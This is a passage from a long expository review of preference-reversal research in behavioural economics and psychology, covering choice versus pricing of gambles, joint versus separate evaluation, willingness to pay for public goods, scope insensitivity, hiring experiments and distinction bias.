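Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a different reversal in 1988. They described two candidates for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, while Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked A. Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw three of the four scores and filled in the fourth to make the candidates equally good. The scores they wrote usually implied that they would have preferred B.

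For example, suppose B's human relations score is missing and someone fills in 85 to make B as good as A. This person treats A's advantage of 8 technical points as equal to 9 human relations points, so B's real score of 91 makes B better by that person's standard. Anyone who chooses A when B has its real score must think those 8 technical points are worth at least 15 human relations points, or nearly two per technical point.

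Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explain this by the prominence principle, which holds that the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. A chooser can decide on the grounds that engineers need technical knowledge above all, but that reason isn't enough for someone filling in a number, who has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other.

When the missing score is a technical one, compatibility predicts that technical scores will count for more, which favours A, while prominence predicts that they will still count for less than in a choice. Evaluability can't easily explain the engineer result, because people see both candidates in both tasks.

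Ratings can also disagree with choices. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw several products at once. People who chose one product tended to pick a cheaper one, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson suggest that price matters more in choices because it is easy to compare across products, and brand matters more in ratings because it brings richer associations to mind. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 didn't reduce the difference. Hsee and colleagues reply that most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, so they learned little from the range.

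### Hard comparisons

Under both compatibility and prominence, people weigh attributes differently in different tasks. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the weights stay the same, so people can have a single stable preference. But some options are hard to compare, and this difficulty distorts prices in a way that it doesn't distort choices.

How easy it is to compare two options depends on the difference in their value divided by the sum of their differences on each attribute. If every point counts equally for the two engineers, B's total is 7 points higher. They differ by 8 points on one score and 15 on the other, which adds up to 23, so the ratio is 7/23, or about 0.3. If B had the better score on both, there would be no trade-off and the ratio would be 1, the highest possible.

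Shubatt and Yang tested this measure by asking participants to find the cheapest phone plan for an imaginary customer. Some questions appeared twice. People gave different answers the second time about 5% of the time when one plan was better in almost every respect, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. The difference remained when the researchers held the better plan's savings constant.

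When people choose between two bets, difficulty makes their choices less reliable, but they still pick the bet they prefer more than half the time. Shubatt and Yang model pricing, by contrast, as a list of choices between the bet and various sure amounts, from nothing up to the bet's prize. Someone who has no idea where the bet belongs on this list will put it near the middle, and someone with a rough idea will put it somewhere between their estimate and the middle.

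The middle of the $-bet's list is $11.75, far more than the bet is worth. A 19% chance of $23.50 is also very unlike a sure payment, so people find it hard to price, and their answers are pulled strongly toward the middle of the list. The middle of the P-bet's list is about $2.38, which would pull its price down, but a 94% chance of $4.75 is so similar to a sure $4.75 that people can price it quite accurately.

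To see how this produces a reversal, take someone who really values the P-bet at $4.40 and the $-bet at $3.50. Suppose the pull takes their price one-tenth of the way to the middle for the P-bet and three-tenths of the way for the $-bet:

- **P-bet:** 0.9 × $4.40 + 0.1 × $2.38 ≈ $4.20
- **$-bet:** 0.7 × $3.50 + 0.3 × $11.75 ≈ $5.98

This person would usually choose the P-bet but ask a higher price for the $-bet. The fractions are invented. In the model, the pull arises because people make the best guess they can from a vague impression.

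### Changing the unit

If preferences reverse because the $-bet is hard to compare with money, the reversal should disappear when people value the bets in a unit that is easier to compare with the $-bet. Shubatt and Yang therefore asked some participants what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. This makes the $-bet easy to value, because a 19% chance of $23.50 is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24. The P-bet is now harder to value, so people's answers for it should move up towards the middle of the list of chances.

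In one test, 151 people chose between P-bets and $-bets and also valued each bet, either in money or in chances of winning $24. A clear majority of choices favoured the P-bets. The P-bets also got higher average values in chances, but the $-bets got higher average values in money. The medians showed much the same pattern, so a few extreme answers can't explain it.

Compatibility also predicts this result. If people answer with a probability, the probability of winning should count for more, which favours the P-bet. Prominence explains the result less well, because it concerns the difference between choosing and giving a number, and people gave a number in both versions.

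The experiments contain better evidence for the explanation based on difficulty of comparison. Participants' reported uncertainty about their valuations was 56% higher for the $-bets than for the P-bets when they answered in money, but 16% lower when they answered in chances. The compatibility explanation makes no prediction about uncertainty. Among those who answered in money, reversals were also about 16 percentage points more common in the less certain half, although that difference could be due to chance.

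In another experiment, with 302 people, some participants put a cash value on various chances of winning a prize. They overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, a pattern that prospect theory attributes to decision weights. But when other participants stated what chance of the prize would be as good as a given sum of cash, the pattern reversed. If people always distorted probabilities in the same way, it shouldn't matter whether they stated the cash value or the chance. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts the reversal, because the answers in both versions are pulled towards the middle of the list people are using.

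The same model applies to delayed payments. Shubatt and Yang asked 152 people about options such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. People tended to choose the earlier payments but put a higher present value on the later ones. When asked instead what delay would make $27.50 as good as each option, they valued the earlier payments more highly. Compatibility can explain this pattern, since answering in days should make the delay count for more, but explanations designed specifically for gambles can't.

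### How much disagreement could noise produce?

In Shubatt and Yang's model, errors push prices in a particular direction. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues ask how much choices and valuations could disagree if neither were biased.

Suppose someone thinks a bet is worth exactly $10 but makes random errors, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in valuations. If we offer them a choice between the bet and a sure $12, they take the money 69% of the time. If we ask what the bet is worth, they name a sum below $12 84% of the time, so they seem more willing to take risks when they choose. If the sure amount is $8, they take the money 31% of the time but value the bet below $8 only 16% of the time, so they seem more cautious when they choose. The two percentages are equal only when the sure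 amount is $10.

Compatibility predicts that people will favour the safer bet when they choose and the riskier one when they name a price. If the disagreement is only noise, its direction should depend on how good a safer option the experimenter happens to offer. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices are about twice as variable as valuations. In about 70% of the data from their more recent experiments, the safer option was worth less than the amount people on average said would match the riskier one, which is when noisy choices look too cautious.

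The gap between choices and prices can be larger in a group of people with different preferences. Suppose half the group prefers the safer bet and always chooses it, but makes so many pricing errors that it prices the safer bet higher only half the time. The other half prefers the riskier bet and always prices it higher, but chooses at random. Overall, 75% of people will choose the safer bet and 25% will price it higher, although nobody's preference has changed. The example is contrived, but it shows why a difference between two percentages can't prove that people lack stable preferences.

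O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and valuations are possible if preferences are stable, under stronger or weaker assumptions about noise. They then checked 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 more recent ones. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the more recent ones, as the traditional account predicts. The table gives the share of experiments in which they could reject stable preferences. Symmetric noise means errors that are as likely to be too high as too low.

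| Assumptions | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in choices and valuations | 67% | 55% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are spread symmetrically | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

Most earlier researchers used the test in the first row, which assumes without good reason that choosing and pricing are equally noisy. Its high figures are therefore weak evidence that preferences change. The low figures in the rows below aren't strong evidence that preferences are stable, because even the assumptions in the second row allow half of all possible combinations of results, so an experiment can easily pass the test when people's preferences do change.

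The recent experiments allow a stricter test because the same people made choices and gave valuations. Assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in only about half of the groups. They tended to be more cautious when choosing between a sure sum and a bet with two possible outcomes, and less cautious when the bet had three. When both options were bets, the difference had no consistent direction.

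The bell-curve assumption is doubtful because the valuations were visibly lopsided, and this could explain some of the rejections. Still, choices and valuations probably differ for reasons other than random error. There is weaker evidence that they differ in the direction that compatibility predicts, at least outside the kind of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic used. For bets of that kind, Shubatt and Yang's results are hard to explain by unbiased noise alone, because the bet usually chosen was not the one with the higher median price.

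### Scale or evaluation mode?

In the classic experiment, people see both bets when they choose but usually price them one at a time, so the reversal could come from whether they see the bets together or separately instead of from the response scale.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien, 2004) reports two experiments in which people either chose gambles to play or named their lowest selling prices for them. They considered the gambles either in pairs or separately. Whether choosing or pricing, people favoured the riskier gambles when they considered them separately and the safer ones when they considered them in pairs. The classic reversal between choices and prices disappeared as long as people considered the gambles the same way for both tasks.

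Schmeltzer and colleagues interpret this as support for the evaluability hypothesis, but that hypothesis seems to predict the opposite, that the safer gamble should do better when people see it alone. People know that probabilities run from 0 to 100%, so they should easily recognize a 94% chance as good, while it is harder to say whether $23.50 is a large prize. Shubatt and Yang's model fits the direction of the result better, at least for prices. In their model, a risky gamble is hard to compare with money, which raises the price people give it.

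Evaluation mode can't be the whole explanation. Shubatt and Yang's participants valued each bet against its own list in both units, yet their ranking of the bets depended on whether they answered in money or in chances. The classic reversal therefore seems to occur only when people value the bets separately and in money. It disappears when they price the bets in pairs or value them separately in chances. Because both conditions seem necessary, we can't sensibly assign a percentage of the effect to each.

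A third influence is the presence of other choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues review experiments in which people picked the safer of two options more often when the choice stood alone than when the same choice was one row in a list of similar ones. In both cases, people saw both options and answered with a choice. The other rows on the list may have affected what seemed a reasonable answer, as they do in Shubatt and Yang's model.

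Changing the response scale is enough to cause other reversals. People saw both engineers and all the microwaves however they were asked to answer, and their preferences still differed. A researcher who shows options side by side can therefore expect choices and prices to agree better for gambles, but choices may still disagree with ratings.

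## Do the effects reach judgments about lives, public causes and the far future?

Lawsuits over environmental damage can depend on the value of things that have no market price, such as the survival of an obscure species. Economists estimate these values by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay. Psychologists who doubted this method ran many of the experiments on how people judge public causes.

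### Choosing between causes and paying for them

In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) questioned 1,441 visitors at a science museum in San Francisco. Visitors read each problem as a headline, followed by one sentence about a remedy. In one problem, skin cancer from sun exposure was common among farm workers, and the remedy was free medical check-ups. In another, hunters had nearly wiped out several Australian mammal species, and the remedy was a fund for safe breeding areas.

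Some visitors said how much they would contribute to each of about ten causes, with instructions to consider each one separately. Most questionnaires ended by asking visitors which of two causes they hadn't yet seen they would choose if the budget would cover only one. When the choice was between the check-ups and the mammals, 72 people picked the check-ups and 31 picked the mammals. Among those who stated contributions, 33 offered more for the check-ups, 36 offered more for the mammals, and 43 offered the same for both.

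The table gives the results for all seven pairs in which one problem concerned human health or safety and the other concerned the environment. The last column excludes people who offered equal amounts.

| Health or safety problem | Environmental problem | Chose health or safety | Offered more for health or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead paint in homes | Elephants | 73% | 54% |
| Skin cancer in farm workers | Australian mammals | 70% | 48% |
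| Skin cancer in farm workers | Dolphins | 72% | 45% |
| Multiple myeloma | Coral reefs | 55% | 30% |
| Earthquake safety | Spotted owls | 50% | 25% |
| Toxic spills | Sharp drop in visibility in national parks | 68% | 40% |
| Carbon dioxide | Mild drop in visibility in national parks | 74% | 48% |

Health and safety problems always did better in choices than in contributions, by an average of 66% to 41%, and each difference was statistically significant. In five other pairs, where both problems were of the same kind, the two methods gave similar results.

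This is strong evidence that the method affects how much weight people give to human health. It is weaker evidence of a reversal for any particular pair, because in every pair at least one of the two majorities, for health in choices or for the environment in contributions, could be due to chance. For example, people split 60 to 50 when choosing between myeloma and coral reefs, and 33 to 36 when paying for skin cancer check-ups or mammals.

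Like the study of the quarrelling neighbours, this study changed both the evaluation mode and the response scale. Kahneman and Ritov attributed the result to the scale. They thought health was the more prominent consideration, so it counted for more when people chose than when they gave a price.

Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found a similar pattern when they compared cleaner air with better consumer goods. Hsee and colleagues describe one comparison, between better air quality in Denver and adding a video recorder to one's television. People overwhelmingly chose the better air quality, but most would pay more for the video recorder when they considered the two separately.

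Irwin and colleagues attribute this to both prominence and scale compatibility. Clean air is the more important good, which helps it in a choice, while a video recorder is the kind of thing people are used to pricing. But when they offered the choice, they asked both which improvement was more valuable and which one people would pay more for, so thinking about money is unlikely to be the whole reason the video recorder did well in the separate judgments.

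Hsee and colleagues suggest another possibility. Choosing a small luxury over clean air for a whole city may feel selfish. A person who puts a price on clean air doesn't face that choice, and may think only about what they would personally gain.

### Each problem against its own kind

Kahneman later preferred an explanation based on norm theory, which he had developed with Dale Miller. According to this theory, when people consider something by itself, they think of similar things and judge it against them. Most people would call a subcompact car small and a bald eagle big, because they compare the car with other cars and the eagle with other birds.

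In the same way, a rise in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among elderly people may seem a fairly minor public health problem, while the destruction of coral reefs seems a major ecological one. All health problems harm people, so harming people doesn't make myeloma stand out among them. That harm affects the judgment only when people compare myeloma with a problem that doesn't harm people directly.

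Hsee and colleagues combine norm theory with evaluability. They think people can't easily tell how important a problem is in absolute terms, but can tell whether it is serious for a problem of its kind. Other problems of that kind serve as the standard of comparison, as the cup did in the ice cream study, where a smaller serving looked generous because it overflowed.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, tested this with the same two problems. Participants judged one problem by itself (separate judgment), then read about the other and considered both before judging the second (joint judgment). In one study, 100 museum visitors rated, on a scale from 0 to 6, how important each problem was and how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to a solution. In another, 130 residents of Austin, Texas, rated satisfaction on the same scale,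 and 261 said how much they would contribute.

| Measure | Reefs, judged first | Myeloma, judged first | Reefs, judged second | Myeloma, judged second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 3.78 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction (museum) | 3.54 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction (Austin) | 3.47 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| Contribution (Austin) | $45 | $69 | $59 | $109 |

Coral reefs scored higher than myeloma when each person saw only one problem, but myeloma scored higher when people saw both. The response scale stayed the same within each row, so prominence in choices can't explain the reversal. Most of the change was in the ratings of myeloma, which rose by about a point.

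Myeloma received more money whether people judged it first or second, so the contributions did not reverse. The comparison widened the gap from $24 to $50. Norm theory predicts that a comparison will help myeloma relative to the reefs, and all four measures support this. The theory doesn't predict which problem will start ahead, and that seems to vary. In the 1994 study, 46 museum visitors offered more for the reefs and 20 offered more for myeloma.

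The contributions also help to answer an objection to the ratings. Someone who rates a problem as "important" may mean important for a health problem, and the comparison may only change what they take the word to mean. A dollar means the same thing with or without the comparison, so if the comparison affects the amounts people offer, it has probably changed how they value the problems.

The clearest reversal Kahneman and colleagues report comes from unpublished research on punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. They asked 114 people eligible for jury service to set the damages in one or both of two cases. In one, a faulty safety cap had led to a child being seriously injured. In the other, a business had committed fraud. The victims had already received $500,000 in compensation for the injury and $10 million for the fraud.

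People who judged only one case set a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who judged both, 75% punished the injury more heavily, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. Everyone answered in dollars, so the reversal must come from seeing the cases together. Kahneman and colleagues think people judged how outrageous each case was by comparing it with similar cases, until they saw the fraud beside an injured child. The $10 million in compensation may also have served as a starting point for people who saw only the fraud, and lost its influence on those who saw both cases.

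### Why numbers have so little effect

Norm theory also suggests that people will have trouble judging the size of a problem, since thinking of similar cases doesn't tell them how many birds or lives is a lot. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

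Kahneman and colleagues collect other results of this kind.

| What people would pay for | Increase in the amount | Increase in stated payment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 28% |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented | 3 times | 29% |
| Lives saved | 10 times | None |
| Reduction in the risk of death from chlorinated water | About 600 times | About 300% |

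They argue that people respond mainly to a typical example. The question about birds brings to mind an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and people's feelings about that image determine how much they offer. The image is the same whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Hsee and colleagues add that people don't know whether 20,000 is a large number of birds to die in oil ponds, so the number is hard to evaluate alone. This fits the exception in the table. The lower risk from chlorinated water was 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and even someone who knows nothing about water treatment can see that this is tiny.

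Words can make size easier to judge. Some of Kahneman and Ritov's visitors read about a "mild" increase in anaemia and others about a "sharp" one. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for government action averaged 1.93 for the mild increase and 2.58 for the sharp one. Such words reliably affected support across three problems. This isn't a framing effect, because a mild increase and a sharp one are different facts. By contrast, visitors' support for cleaning up old toxic waste dumps was almost the same for 4 dumps as for 20. The word "sharp" already includes a judgment about size, which readers of "20" have to make for themselves.

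### Is it irrational to ignore the number?

People can reasonably pay less than 100 times as much to save 100 times as many birds, because their money is limited and the first birds saved may matter more than later ones. Economists such as Peter Diamond propose a more lenient test than strict proportion. What people would pay for two goods together should equal what they would pay for the first, plus what they would pay for the second once they have the first, with an allowance for the money already spent.

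Defenders of contingent valuation have argued that budgets and substitutes explain the flat responses. Someone who has paid to clean up some of Ontario's lakes, for instance, might care less about the rest. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small to strain anyone's budget, and that reminding people of substitutes hardly changes their answers. They also point out that, if the defenders were right, polluters could nearly satisfy the public by cleaning a few lakes.

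One study claimed to show that people do respond to quantity, but its result may reflect which species were added rather than how many. Participants offered more money to help four species harmed by pollution in Los Angeles Harbor than to help two of them. The two were obscure fish, and the species added were the peregrine falcon and the bald eagle. People may have offered more because they care more about eagles than about kelp bass.

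Kahneman and Ritov think that people who answer these questions are supporting a good cause, and that the amount they offer expresses how strongly they feel about it. They doubt that people are trying to buy anything, since someone who offers $10 for famine relief knows that it will hardly affect the famine. A donor can reasonably feel as strongly about famine in Ethiopia as about famine in Africa as a whole. This view makes the answers easier to defend, but it also means that they don't measure how good it would be to save a given number of lives or birds.

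People can feel more strongly about part of a problem than about the whole. Visitors who read about a threat to reptiles on the Mexican coast offered $3.48 on average, while those who read about a threat to sea turtles there offered $4.97. For a rise in myeloma, visitors offered an average of $12.80 when the headline didn't mention age, $17.35 when it mentioned young people, and $8.55 when it mentioned the elderly. These results resemble the less-is-better effect, although a visitor could reasonably think a rise among the young was worse than one that might be mostly among the old.

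People also respond to proportions when they should arguably respond to totals. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, which found that a programme expected to save a given number of lives got more support when fewer lives were at risk. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two programmes to protect birds in a forest. One would save 20% of 50,000 birds, or 10,000, and the other would save 80% of 5,000, or 4,000. They expect the 80% programme to look better when each is judged alone, because people can easily tell that 80% is a large share.

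### How much of this does comparison remove?

If people ignore numbers because they can't evaluate them, seeing several numbers should help, and Hsee and colleagues report that it does. Frederick and Fischhoff found in 1998 that people responded much more to quantity when they valued several amounts than when different groups each valued one. Jonathan Baron found that the preference for saving a large proportion was weaker in joint evaluation. The survey about birds didn't include a joint condition, so it can't show how much people would have offered for 2,000 birds if they had also seen 200,000.

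Part of the improvement may come from people guessing that the researcher expects the number to matter, since it is the only thing that changes from one question to the next. Kahneman and colleagues think that varying the number draws attention to it and gives people a standard by which to judge it.

Even then, people don't use the number as they should. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov told participants how far the populations of various species, ranging from appealing to unappealing, had declined in a coastal preserve. Participants rated the problem's importance, or said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would redirect to it. A larger decline increased both measures, but by almost the same amount whether people liked the species or not.

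An invented example shows what is odd about this. Suppose someone cares about dolphins at a level of 6 and about a dull species of lizard at a level of 2. If the loss is proportional to the share of the population that dies, it can be found by multiplying:

- **Dolphins:** a 10% decline counts as 0.6 and a 50% decline as 3.0, a difference of 2.4
- **Lizards:** a 10% decline counts as 0.2 and a 50% decline as 1.0, a difference of 0.8

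The larger decline should therefore matter three times as much for dolphins. The participants instead behaved as if they were adding, say, 1 point for a small decline and 3 for a large one, whatever the species. Their scores would be 7 and 9 for dolphins, and 3 and 5 for lizards. A person who adds in this way treats the size of the loss as one more feature of the problem, when it should determine how much the other features count.

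A broader comparison can also change the amounts people offer. Kemp and Maxwell (1993) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills off the coast of Alaska, and the average was $85. In a second version, they asked what people would pay for environmental protection in general and had them divide the money among narrower causes, which left 29 cents for Alaskan oil spills. These people could see how many other causes needed money, so 29 cents may be the better-informed answer. But it would be hard to argue that either figure measures what preventing the spills is worth to them.

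### Mixed outcomes and changes over time

A possible future usually combines good and bad features, as did the congressional candidate in Lowenthal's experiment who would create 5,000 jobs but had a conviction. People voted for this candidate over a rival with a clean record, but rated the rival higher when they judged the two separately. In the separate ratings, the conviction mattered more than the jobs because it was easier to evaluate, even though it was a small fault and the jobs were a large benefit.

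People voted in one condition and gave ratings in the other, so the reversal could come partly from the response scale. Hsee and colleagues also took the result from an unpublished working paper and don't report how many people took part or how large the difference was. The study therefore illustrates well how evaluability could affect judgments of public outcomes, but it provides little evidence of the size of the effect.

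In Hsee's salary experiment, also unpublished, people who saw only one salary judged it more favorably if it rose over time than if it fell, although the falling salary paid more in total. Hsee and colleagues think this is because people enjoy improvement and dislike decline.

The same thing could happen with descriptions of societies. A rich country in slow decline might seem worse than a poor country making steady progress when the two are judged separately, even if people in the rich country were better off in every year described. This is an extrapolation from salaries. A reader might also have good reasons to care about the direction of change, such as what it suggests about later years.

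### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Almost all of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies that compared people's answers to such questions with what they did, and conclude that people substantially overstate what they would pay. The ranking of causes would stay the same if everyone overstated by the same factor for every cause, but people might exaggerate more for causes that make them look generous. We can't tell from an average overstatement whether they do.

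The amounts people offer usually have little or no correlation with their income or their interest in environmental issues. We would expect stronger correlations if the differences between people's offers were real, so this is another sign that the amounts are partly arbitrary.

Kahneman and colleagues accept that someone could agree with them about surveys and still believe that people follow standard economic theory when a decision has consequences. They think many real actions also express feelings about whatever a person happens to be considering. Grether and Plott's results give this view some support, because the reversal between choosing and pricing gambles survived when people were paid according to their answers. But people know more about winning money than about saving coral reefs, and a gamble can be played for real in a laboratory. To show that a reversal between causes survives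 in real donations, experiments would need to have people give away their own money in both joint and separate evaluation.

### From present problems to the far future

The reefs, birds and patients in these experiments all exist now. To measure the size of any effect on judgments about future lives or human extinction, we need studies that ask about them directly, and psychologists have run some. We can also draw some predictions from the explanations for the present cases.

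Population size is probably as hard to evaluate as the number of birds. People who read about a future with 10 billion people may rate it about the same as others rate an otherwise identical future with 100 billion, responding mainly to the typical life they imagine. If both futures appear together, the number should matter more, but people may add it to their rating of the typical life when they ought to multiply the two. If those lives are bad, adding would underestimate how much worse the larger population is.

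People need no comparison to recognize that a catastrophe killing everyone would be terrible. The number of people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries is much harder to judge, so it may have little influence even on someone who thinks it should count.

Norm theory is less helpful here, because it isn't clear what people would compare a far future with. They might use the present, other disasters or futures they know from fiction, and each comparison would make a different future look good. A researcher could supply a range, as Hsee did for the CD changers, but nobody knows the smallest and largest populations humanity might have in a thousand years.

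## Which way of asking comes closest to what people value?

Museum visitors who rated one problem at a time rated the loss of coral reefs as more important than a rise in myeloma, while those who had read about both rated myeloma as more important. To report what these visitors valued, a researcher has to choose which ratings to use or conclude that the visitors had no settled ranking.

### The case for comparing options

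People who see two options together can tell when one contains everything in the other. Marginal Revolution repeats an example that Cass Sunstein took from the economist John List. One package holds ten valuable baseball cards, and the other holds ten valuable cards and three cheaper ones. People tend to value the smaller package more when they see only one, and the larger package more when they see both. The less-is-better effect is more clearly a mistake here than with the dinnerware, because cheap cards are easy to keep, while broken saucers are a nuisance to get rid of. It is hard to think of a good reason to pay less for the larger package, so the separate judgments are almost certainly wrong.

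Comparison also makes people respond more to quantities, which seems an improvement when the quantities are lives or birds.

Seeing candidates together may also weaken the influence of stereotypes on hiring. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) tested this with American students in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016. Some students were paid to do two rounds of a task, either adding up two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Another 554 students played employers. Each employer learned a candidate's sex and first-round score, along with a few filler facts, and knew that the average score was 10. The employer could hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and received $1 for every correct answer the person hired had given in the second round.

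Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. First-round scores predicted second-round scores well, and the candidate's sex did not reliably predict them, so employers had no financial reason to consider sex. The table gives the results for the arithmetic task when the woman had the higher score.

| Candidate | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen beside the other |
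|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, employers chose the below-average candidate about 51% of the time in separate evaluation and 8% in joint evaluation. Part of the drop comes from the extra option in joint evaluation, but if employers had chosen at random, that option would only have lowered the rate from 50% to about 33%.

Bohnet and her co-authors also ran a small control experiment in which employers saw the second-round score that would determine the employers' pay. For the arithmetic task, 35% hired the man and 41% the woman. For the word task, 55% hired the man and 56% the woman. The employers in the main experiment therefore seem to have been mistaken about how men and women would perform, rather than averse to hiring either.

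The experiment provides better evidence that comparison makes employers use scores than that it makes them abandon stereotypes. When Bohnet and colleagues analysed both changes at once, only the greater influence of scores was statistically significant. The two candidates also never had equal scores, and an employer choosing between a man and a woman with equal scores might well fall back on the stereotype.

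### The case for judging options alone

People usually live with the option they chose without the alternatives there to compare it with. Someone buying a house, for example, compares several but then lives in one. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that comparing options side by side makes people notice differences that will hardly affect them later, and so overestimate how much those differences will matter. They call this mistake distinction bias.

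In the first experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. Some considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Others considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures seen | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
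| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one figure were about equally happy to sell 80, 160 or 240 copies. Those who saw all four expected to be unhappy with 80, although it was a good result for anyone who didn't know about the higher figures.

Hsee and Zhang explain this by evaluability. Selling no copies is plainly bad even without a comparison, so the difference between 0 and 80 copies matters in both joint and separate ratings. The difference between 160 and 240 matters mainly to someone who sees both numbers. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with grades from a professor, the joint and separate ratings were almost identical, presumably because students know exactly how good a B is.

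The students only imagined selling books, and the flat separate ratings may partly reflect how people use a rating scale. Someone who has sold 80 copies and someone who has sold 240 might both circle 7 to mean "happy", even if one of them feels much better.

Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments meets both objections, because it used real tasks and produced a reversal. They offered students in China a choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Most (65%) chose the failure and the larger chocolate. The share was the same among students who chose for somebody else, even though they were told to make that person as happy as possible and knew that the person would never hear of the alternative.

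Other students did one of the tasks without a choice. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a failure rated the whole experience −0.71 on average, and those who wrote about a success rated it 2.41. The students choosing for others had expected the larger chocolate to be much more enjoyable than the smaller one (2.67 versus 0.47), but the people who ate the chocolates enjoyed them about equally (1.65 and 1.94).

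Most people seem to have wanted the option that would make them happier but misjudged which one that was, rather than caring more about something else, such as getting the most chocolate. When Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students only which option would make other participants happier, 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the 2004 experiments and replicated the result for the book of poems. FORRT's database of replications lists the project's overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*.

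Distinction bias is a mistake in predicting how an outcome will feel, but people also value many things that they won't feel. Someone deciding whether to save 2,000 birds or 20,000 isn't predicting their own happiness. The other 18,000 birds will live or die whether or not anyone compares the two figures, so a judgment that doesn't account for them leaves out something important.

### Is either mode reliable in general?

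Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither judging options separately nor comparing them is reliable in general. People judging an option alone may ignore an important feature because they can't evaluate it. People comparing options may give too much weight to a feature that hardly affects their experience, or the contrast may distort their judgment. Both methods also leave people open to manipulation. An ice cream seller whose customers see only one serving can use a smaller cup to make it look bigger, while an electronics shop can put two products side by side to draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice at home. Sunstein concludes that the right method depends on the purpose of the judgment, such as preventing discrimination or increasing consumers' welfare.

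His claim is easiest to test when something other than the judgment itself shows who was right. The hiring experiment measured this by the number of correct answers in the second round, and employers did better when they compared candidates. Hsee and Zhang tell a story about a buyer who would have done better with separate evaluation. He was choosing between two equally expensive pairs of speakers, one attractive and one ugly. He compared them carefully in a soundproof room, found that the ugly pair sounded slightly better, and bought it. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and he soon moved them to the basement.

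The two cases suggest, as a rough rule, that a separate judgment is probably closer to what people value when an option matters because of how someone will experience it. A comparison is probably closer when the option matters because of a quantity, such as work done or lives saved, that makes a difference whether or not anyone notices it.

Punitive damages don't fit this rule well. People set a far lower penalty for a business fraud when they also saw the case of an injured child. If the penalty is meant to deter fraud, it should depend on the harm fraud does and on how often the culprits escape. The child's case affects neither, so there is no reason to trust the lower figure. But there is little reason to trust the higher one either, because people who saw only the fraud probably judged how outrageous it was compared with other frauds. Sunstein thinks "global evaluation", with everything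 relevant in view, would be much better where it is possible, but that it often isn't. He takes the same position in *Decisions about Decisions* (2023).

For some moral questions, people can't agree on whether to judge cases separately or together until they agree on the answer, because no later score or happiness rating could show which way is right. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, of dilemmas in which someone kills one person to save others. When people judged the cases separately, they thought it worse to kill directly and save many than to kill indirectly and save a few. When they judged the cases together, the ranking reversed. Someone who thinks the number saved should decide will trust the joint judgments, because comparison makes the number easier to use. Someone who thinks the way of killing matters more can argue that seeing a large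 number beside a small one distracts people from how the person was killed.

### How much unreliability does framing imply?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that people shouldn't trust their moral intuitions without further support, because framing affects those intuitions. Like many philosophers, he counts order effects as framing. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that his conclusion depends on how often irrelevant features change people's answers, and that Sinnott-Armstrong never worked this out.

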